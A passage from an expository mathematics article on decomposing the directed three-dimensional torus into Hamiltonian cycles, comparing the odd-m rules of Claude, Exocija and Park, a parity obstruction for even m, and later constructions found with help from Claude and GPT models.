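| 2 | (i+2, j−2[i=−2]) if j is not −1, and (i+1, j−2[i=−1]) if it is |

The formula for cycle 1 restates the round described in Knuth's proof. The clock is i, with d = −2, and i takes every value because m is odd. In each turn of the clock, j rises by 1 in each of the m rounds and by an extra 1 in the round that starts with i = 2. The total rise is m+1, which is 1 mod m, so cycle 1 is Hamiltonian by Park's criterion.

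Cycle 0 needs an extra argument because its i changes only when j = −1 and the step in j depends on i. Layer 0 bumps i if j = −1 and k otherwise. The resulting value of i, written i', stays fixed for the rest of the round. The middle layers together lower j by 2 unless i' = −1, and the last layer raises j by 1 unless i' = 0. These changes give the three values of d.

Now count positions in each row by steps instead of by j itself. For a given i, let n be the number of steps of that row's size d that lead from j = −1 to the current j. At m = 5 the values of j are:

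| | d | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| i = 1, 2 or 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| i = 4 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each round raises n by 1. If n was 0, then j was −1, so i also rises by 1 and the route enters the next row at n = 1. This is the odometer with n as the first dial and i as the second, so cycle 0 is Hamiltonian. The change of coordinates works only if each j in a row has a different n. Steps of 1 or −1 guarantee this, but steps of −2 in the row i = 0 do so only for odd m.

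Cycle 2 is similar, with the coordinates exchanged. Knuth's proof shows that for odd m, the cycle visits all m values of i in one row of constant j before moving to the next row, and visits all m rows before returning to the first. If we count the steps within a row and number the rows in the order visited, cycle 2 becomes an odometer too.

All three cycles therefore need steps of 2 to reach every value mod m, which happens only when m is odd. Most of these steps come from the number of middle layers, which is m−2. A coordinate that a cycle bumps in every middle layer moves by m−2, which is −2 mod m for every m.

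### Exocija's rule

Claude's rule consults i in some layers and j in others. Exocija's consults only j, and only in two layers:

| Layer | Condition | String |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 201 |
| s = 0 | any other j | 021 |
| s from 1 to m−2 | none | 012 |
| s = m−1 | j = 0 | 102 |
| s = m−1 | any other j | 120 |

In the middle layers, cycle 0 always bumps i, cycle 1 always bumps j and cycle 2 always bumps k, with no conditions to check. At m = 101, these layers contain 98% of the vertices. Knuth calls the rule "probably the simplest possible, from the standpoint of computation". Exocija told him on 6 March that the proof came from pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

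The proof, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, works out the three return maps:

| Cycle | Where one round takes (i, j) | Step of the clock j | Total change in i per turn of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (i−1−[j=−1], j+1) | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | (i+[j=−1]+[j=2], j−2) | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | (i+1−[j=−1], j+1) | 1 | −1 |

Here j is the clock in all three cycles, so Park's criterion applies directly to each. In cycle 0, i falls by 1 in each of the m rounds and by an extra 1 when j = −1, so the total change is −m−1, which is −1 mod m. In cycle 2, i rises by 1 in every round except the one with j = −1, so the total change is m−1, which is also −1 mod m. Neither cycle requires m to be odd.

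Cycle 1 does require it, and for two reasons. The clock moves in steps of −2, and each full turn moves i by 2, so both steps must reach every value. At m = 5, one turn of the clock takes the route through these layer-0 vertices:

000 → 032 → 014 → 041 → 122 → 203

The second coordinate, j, runs through 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2 before it returns to 0. During that pass, the first coordinate, i, rises by 1 when the route leaves 041, where j = −1, and again when it leaves 122, where j = 2. After five such passes, i has also taken all its values and the route is back at 000. When m = 3, −1 and 2 are the same value, so both rises happen in one round, but i still rises by 2 in each pass.

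The lemma in Exocija's note assumes that no two arcs of the same cycle enter the same vertex, but the note doesn't check this. It is easy to verify, because each layer has one of the safe patterns from exploration 30. Cycle 2 bumps j throughout layer 0 and cycle 0 bumps j throughout layer m−1, while the other two cycles exchange i and k along a line of constant j.

With return maps, the proof for this rule is shorter than the one for Claude's rule, although Knuth suspected that the rule "might perhaps not have the simplest proof". Exocija's maps all have a clock with a fixed step, so the proof consists of three sums. In Claude's cycles 0 and 2, the size of the step differs from row to row, and one has to find new coordinates to see the odometer. The written proof still fills six pages because it spells out every case.

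### Park's rule for odd m

Park's own rule is similar, but it consults k instead of j, and its special layers are 0 and 1. He starts with the string 012 everywhere and makes five Kempe swaps, the exchanges between two cycles that never cause a collision. Two of them run along the line k = 0, one in each special layer. The other three exchange a pair of cycles throughout a layer. The strings that result are:

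| Layer | k = 0 | Any other k |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 021 | 120 |
| s = 1 | 201 | 210 |
| every other layer | 012 | 012 |

Park describes layer-0 vertices by i and k. One round of cycle 0 takes (i, k) to (i−2+[k=0], k+1), cycle 1 takes it to (i+[k=−1], k+1), and cycle 2 takes it to (i+2−2[k=0], k−2). He then gives new coordinates that turn each map into the odometer. For cycle 0, the new coordinates are u = k and v = i+2k. One round raises u by 1. The −2 from i cancels the +2 from 2k, so v rises by 1 if k was 0 and otherwise stays the same. For cycle 2, the change of coordinates involves dividing by −2, which is possible mod m only when m is odd.

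Park's rule and Exocija's are almost the same. We can rename i, j and k in Exocija's rule as j, k and i, and cycles 0, 1 and 2 as cycles 1, 2 and 0. Raising the new i by 1 at every vertex then moves the special layers from m−1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The result is Park's table, except that the exceptional line in layer 1 is k = −1 instead of k = 0.

For odd m, the exceptional line of either layer can be at any value of k and the rule still gives a decomposition. Park's criterion depends on the sum over a full turn of the clock, which includes each exception once, wherever it occurs. Knuth's count of 760 leaves out most of these variants because they test for values other than 0 and m−1, so they are not Claude-like in his sense.

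For even m the position does matter, because the clock of the cycle with steps of −2 runs through only the odd values or only the even ones. In Exocija's cycle 1, the two exceptions are at j = −1, which is odd, and at j = 2, which is even. Each half of the clock therefore contains one exception and moves i by 1 per turn, so the cycle splits into two loops of m³/2 steps. In Park's cycle 2, both exceptions occur at k = 0, so the odd half contains none. It forms m loops, each of which closes after one turn of the clock. The even half forms two more, for a total of m+2.

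| | Claude's rule | Exocija's rule | Park's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates it consults besides s | i and j | j | k |
| Layers with an exceptional line | all m | 2 | 2 |
| Exceptional vertices at m = 101 | 10,201 | 202 | 202 |
| Cycles that need m to be odd | 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |

Park's parity argument shows that no rule built from 012 by Kempe swaps can make the remaining cycle in the last row Hamiltonian too, whichever lines are chosen.

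### More than three dimensions

The question extends to a grid with d coordinates, where d arcs leave each of the m^d vertices and the goal is to split the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. Prime dimensions need separate constructions, but Park can build decompositions in many other dimensions from those in smaller dimensions. If a decomposition exists in dimension a for side m and in dimension b for side m^a, then one exists in dimension ab for side m.

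In April, *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus* (Park, 2026) proved that a decomposition exists in five dimensions for every odd m from 3 up. Within each layer but one, Park's rule makes the same choice at every vertex. In the remaining layer, the choice depends on which of five layer coordinates are 0. The five cycles are rotated copies of one another up to a shift, so a single return map covers them all. (Claude had tried to save work by rotation in exploration 27, but in three dimensions its three cycles collided.) The case m = 3 is too small for the general calculation, so Park settles it by printing a loop of 81 vertices. In May, *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (Park, 2026) proved the same result for seven dimensions. The general construction there needs each of the seven cycles to take a certain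 kind of step in at least one layer, and each layer has room for only one such step, so it requires at least seven layers. For m = 3 and m = 5, Park used solutions found by computer search, with return loops of 729 and 15,625 vertices, and checked them in Lean.

Park later proved the result for every dimension at odd m. His first proof combined separate constructions for dimensions 2, 3, 5 and 7. In June, *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* (Park, 2026) replaced these with a single operation based on the odometer.

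The June proof starts with a ring of m points and d parallel arcs from each point to the next. Each of the d cycles goes round the ring on its own arcs. The proof then splits a bundle of parallel arcs in two by adding a new coordinate z. At each vertex it marks about half the cycles in the bundle, and the marked cycles bump z while the others bump the old coordinate. If a cycle is marked at K of its vertices, z rises by K each time the cycle completes its old route, so it remains a single cycle after the split exactly when K has no common factor with m. After d−1 splits, no parallel arcs remain and the graph is the full grid.

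For d = 3 and m = 3, one can mark a different cycle at each of the three points. The cycle marked at 0 moves from (x, z) to (x+1, z+[x=0]), where x is the position on the ring. This is the nine-position odometer. One more split gives a decomposition of the 27-vertex grid.

This method also needs m to be odd, even for d = 3. The first split marks one of three cycles at each of the m points, so the three values of K add up to m. Each K must also have no common factor with m. For odd m, the values 1, 1 and m−2 work. For even m, all three values would have to be odd, but three odd numbers can't add up to an even number.

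GPT-5.5 Pro proposed the splitting idea when Park asked it for a shorter argument. Its version was too general, and a counterexample led to the corrected theorem. By 17 September 2026, Park had extended the result to even m with further constructions, so decompositions exist for every dimension of at least 2 and every m of at least 3. Lean has checked this theorem too, though the check relies on 106 finite computations that require trusting Lean's compiler as well as its usual proof checker.

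## Even m: why the rule fails and what replaced it

When m is even, Claude's rule still gives every vertex a string and its arcs still never collide, but all three routes break up into separate loops. The smallest case is m = 4, where the grid has 64 vertices. Following each cycle until it closes, and then starting again from an unvisited vertex, gives ten loops instead of three:

| Cycle | Steps | Layer-0 vertices of the loop, in order |
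|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 031, 121, 112, 103, 130, 220, 211, 202, 233, 301, 310, 323, 332, 013 |
| 0 | 8 | 000, 022 |
| 1 | 32 | 000, 211, 031, 202, 022, 233, 013, 220 |
| 1 | 16 | 103, 310, 121, 332 |
| 1 | 16 | 112, 323, 130, 301 |
| 2 | 24 | 013, 211, 031, 130, 233, 332 |
| 2 | 16 | 000, 202, 022, 220 |
| 2 | 8 | 103, 301 |
| 2 | 8 | 112, 310 |
| 2 | 8 | 121, 323 |

The rule fails for even m because of the steps of 2 that the proof for odd m relies on, and the failure gets worse as m grows. Cycle 0 always has two loops, but cycle 2 has m+1, and at m = 100 the three cycles have a total of 154 loops.

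### The sign of a permutation

One might hope to mend the rule by choosing other lines or other default strings. A parity argument shows that this can't work.

A cycle that enters every vertex once is a permutation of the vertices, since it sends each vertex to the next one. One can build any permutation by swapping two items at a time. The number of swaps can vary, but for a given permutation it is either always even or always odd. The sign of the permutation is +1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd.

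A loop of L vertices takes L−1 swaps, so a permutation of N vertices that forms q loops takes N−q swaps. Here N is m³, which is even when m is even, so the sign is +1 if q is even and −1 if q is odd.

A Hamiltonian cycle has one loop, so its sign is −1, and the product of the signs of three Hamiltonian cycles is also −1. With the string 012 at every vertex, each cycle has m² loops. Since m² is even, all three signs are +1, and so is their product.

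Park proves that a Kempe swap, which exchanges the arcs of two cycles along a closed chain of vertices in one layer, never changes this product.

After the swap, the first cycle sends the chain's vertices to the same set of targets, with each target moved one place along the chain. The second cycle's targets move one place the other way. Rotating ℓ items by one place takes ℓ−1 pairwise swaps in either direction, so the signs of the two cycles either both flip or both stay the same. The third cycle doesn't change, so the product of the three signs stays the same.

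### Why no adjustment helps

Park's theorem implies that every rule built like Claude's fails for every even m. We can build such a rule by starting with 012 everywhere, giving each layer its default string, and then making the exceptions. Exchanging two digits at a time can turn any string into any other, and exchanging two cycles throughout a layer is a Kempe swap because a layer consists of complete chains. Each exception is also a Kempe swap, along a line. The product stays at +1 throughout, so the three cycles can't all be Hamiltonian.

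The choice and number of strings, layers and lines make no difference. If the string in each layer depends on only one coordinate and no arcs collide, the rule must arise in this way. So the pattern Claude noticed in exploration 30, which led it to the solution for odd m, could not have led to one for even m. The theorem probably also explains exploration 21, where a construction looked promising only for odd m. That construction varied the strings within a layer according to i + j, which determines k in a given layer, so its strings also depended on only one coordinate per layer.

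The total of ten loops at m = 4 is even, as the theorem requires, and the count for each cycle also agrees with it. A line at m = 4 has four vertices, so a swap along it flips the signs of both cycles involved, while the swaps of whole layers flip each sign an even number of times. Claude's rule swaps along one line in each of the four layers. Cycle 0 takes part in all four of these swaps, cycle 1 in one and cycle 2 in three. The signs should therefore be +1, −1 and −1, which matches the cycles' 2, 3 and 5 loops.

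The total number of loops must be even, so such a rule can do no better than four loops, with two Hamiltonian cycles and a third that splits into two loops. Exocija's rule achieves this for every even m. For odd m the obstacle does not arise, because the product is +1 both at the start and for three Hamiltonian cycles.

### The case m = 2

Knuth cites Aubert and Schneider's three-page paper on m = 2 without giving their argument, but the signs provide a short proof.

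At m = 2 a layer has four vertices, and there are 6⁴ = 1,296 ways to assign strings to them. Only 24 of these avoid collisions. Six use the same string at all four vertices, and in the other 18 the string depends on a single coordinate. So every collision-free assignment comes from swaps of whole layers and lines, and the total number of loops is always even. Three Hamiltonian cycles are therefore impossible, because they would give an odd total.

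Larger layers allow other patterns. To solve the problem for even m ≥ 4, a rule must include a change that involves all three cycles together and that no series of exchanges between two cycles could produce.

### Claude's attempts

Park's theorem doesn't rule out the individual solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 that Claude found by simulated annealing, because annealing changes strings one at a time and passes through many assignments with collisions.

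Stappers had stopped the first search for a general rule for even m when Claude got stuck, but he tried again for about four hours on 2 March. Claude wrote a program that sets up part of a layered construction, similar to the one for odd m, and then searches for changes that complete it. Stappers told Knuth that Claude spent the last part of the session mostly on making the search faster "instead of looking for an actual construction". He suggested CP-SAT, a solver in Google's open-source OR-Tools, which can require the chosen arcs to form a single closed route. The program then found solutions within seconds, but each still worked for only one value of m.

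### A program from GPT-5.3-Codex and a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro

The first general rule arrived on 4 March, when Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, sent him a program that GPT-5.3-Codex had written for every even m from 8 up. Ho had tested it on all 97 even values from 8 to 200 and on some random ones between 400 and 2000. (At m = 2000 the grid has 8 billion vertices.) He thought a proof by hand would be far more chaotic than for Claude's rule, because "the pattern is way more complex."

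The rule uses 012 in every layer except the last two. In layer m−1, the string is 210 if i is m/2 − 1 or m/2, and 120 otherwise. This exchanges cycles 0 and 1 along two lines, so it leaves the product of the signs at +1. The whole change of sign must therefore happen in layer m−2, where the rule has 39 cases, compared with six in Claude's entire rule. Those 39 cases depend on i, on j and on whether m is a multiple of 4.

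Ho then asked GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released, for a rigorous proof and insight into why the program works. By 6 March he had a 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles*, which he didn't have to edit. Knuth called it "apparently flawless".

The proof arranges layer 0 in m rows of m vertices, using different coordinates for each cycle. From most vertices, one round through the layers takes the cycle to another vertex of the same row. From a few vertices, the last two layers send it into a different row, which is why the paper calls these layers a "splice gadget".

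For cycle 1, only one vertex of the starting row leads out of that row. The route from there passes through every vertex of the other m−1 rows, then returns to the starting row one place further on. The starting row's vertices therefore follow one another in a single loop that, with the route through the other rows, includes every vertex.

Cycles 0 and 2 are harder because three vertices lead out of the starting row. The proof follows the three excursions from row to row and shows that they never meet and together cover all the other rows. It must also determine the order in which they return, since the wrong order could close a loop too early. That order depends on whether m/2 is odd or even, but in both cases the starting row forms a single loop.

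Many steps of the proof substitute coordinates into the table of 39 cases, and the paper works through only some of these substitutions. Ho's tests help check this part, because a wrong entry in the table would probably cause a collision or a short loop at one of the sizes he tried. The proof leaves out m = 4 and m = 6, but both Stappers and Claude had already found individual solutions for those sizes. So by 6 March a decomposition was known for every m above 2, and Knuth added to his note that the even case was "no longer in doubt".

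### Two more constructions

Keston Aquino-Michaels wrote to Knuth next. He had worked with two language-model agents, one GPT and one Claude, that shared their data. They found another rule for odd m and one for even m that Knuth calls elegant and "considerably simpler" than the program from GPT-5.3-Codex. Knuth doesn't give the rule or explain how Aquino-Michaels checked it. *Completing Claude's Cycles*, Aquino-Michaels's 20-page paper, analyzes how the agents worked together, and Knuth was most enthusiastic about that analysis.

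Park had been working on the problem independently. His March paper covers every m from 3 up and uses a rule he calls Route E for even m from 6 up. The special layers are the lowest three, and all the others use 012:

| Layer | Rule |
|---|---|
| s = 2 | 210 if j = 0, otherwise 012 |
| s = 1 | 102 if i = 0, otherwise 201 |
| s = 0 | 120, with exceptions close to the lines i = 0, j = 1 and k = 0 and at a few single vertices |

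Layers 1 and 2 again have exchanges along single lines, so only layer 0 can change the product of the signs. The right sign is necessary but not sufficient. Park first considers a version of layer 0 that works when m leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 6. When the remainder is 4, this version makes cycles 0 and 2 Hamiltonian but leaves cycle 1 in three loops. The total is then five loops, which is odd, as the signs require.

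To see what goes wrong, Park follows cycle 1 only through a line of m vertices in layer 0 and records the order in which the route meets them. At m = 10, with the vertices numbered from 0 to 9, the first version gives

0 → 2 → 5 → 8 → 0, 1 → 4 → 7 → 1 and 3 → 6 → 9 → 3

Most steps add 3, and the exceptions at the ends close each strand on itself. Park therefore adds exceptions along the neighbouring line i = 1 and at a few more vertices. These change the steps in the middle of the strands, so that the route moves between them:

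0 → 2 → 5 → 1 → 3 → 9 → 7 → 4 → 6 → 8 → 0

Route E doesn't cover m = 4, for which Park prints a complete table of strings. A reader can check it by following the three routes, each of which visits all 64 vertices. Park gives a written proof of the general rules and has also formalized both the odd rule and Route E in Lean. He used language models to help with the writing and the code, and verified the mathematics himself.

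### One special layer is enough

By September Park had a much simpler rule that works for every even m from 4 up, with no separate case for m = 4. Only one layer needs more than one string. If that layer is s = 0, its exceptions lie on the lines i = 0, j = 0 and k = 0, which meet at 000:

| Vertices of layer 0 | String |
|---|---|
| 01(−1), (−1)01 and 1(−1)0 | 201 |
| 0(−1)1, 10(−1) and (−1)10 | 120 |
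| the rest of the line i = 0, except 000 | 021 |
| the rest of the line j = 0, except 000 | 210 |
| the rest of the line k = 0, except 000 | 102 |
| 000 and all vertices off the lines | 012 |

Each of the other m−1 layers uses a single string. If m is not a multiple of 3, one of these layers uses 120 and the other m−2 use 201. If m is a multiple of 3, one layer uses 120, three use 201 and the remaining m−5 use 012. The order of the layers doesn't matter.

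Along most of each line, two cycles exchange directions, as in Claude's rule. Near 000, where the three lines meet, the strings 201 and 120 change the directions of all three cycles and link the lines. Compared with a layer that uses 012 throughout, each cycle's targets shift by one place around a closed chain of 2m vertices. This shift takes 2m−1 swaps, an odd number, so all three signs flip and their product becomes −1.

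At m = 4, with 120 in layer 1 and 201 in layers 2 and 3, cycle 0 visits the vertices of layer 0 in this order:

000 → 112 → 220 → 202 → 211 → 323 → 031 → 013 → 022 → 130 → 103 → 121 → 233 → 301 → 310 → 332 → 000

All 16 vertices appear, so the cycle is Hamiltonian. The other two cycles need no separate check, because they are copies of cycle 0 with the coordinates rotated. Park's proof for general m uses the same symmetry and follows only one cycle in detail.

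In exploration 27, Claude had tried this combination of one special layer and rotated cycles, but with 012 in all the other layers, which cannot work. Park's rule avoids this problem by using other strings in those layers. It has exceptions at 3m−3 vertices, the same as the number of conflicts Claude could not resolve.

The rule also fails for the odd m where Claude's succeeds. The chains have 2m vertices whether m is odd or even, so the special layer always flips all three signs. For odd m, the three cycles can all be Hamiltonian only if the product of the signs stays at +1, so at least one cycle is not Hamiltonian. Since the cycles are rotated copies of one another, none of them is Hamiltonian.
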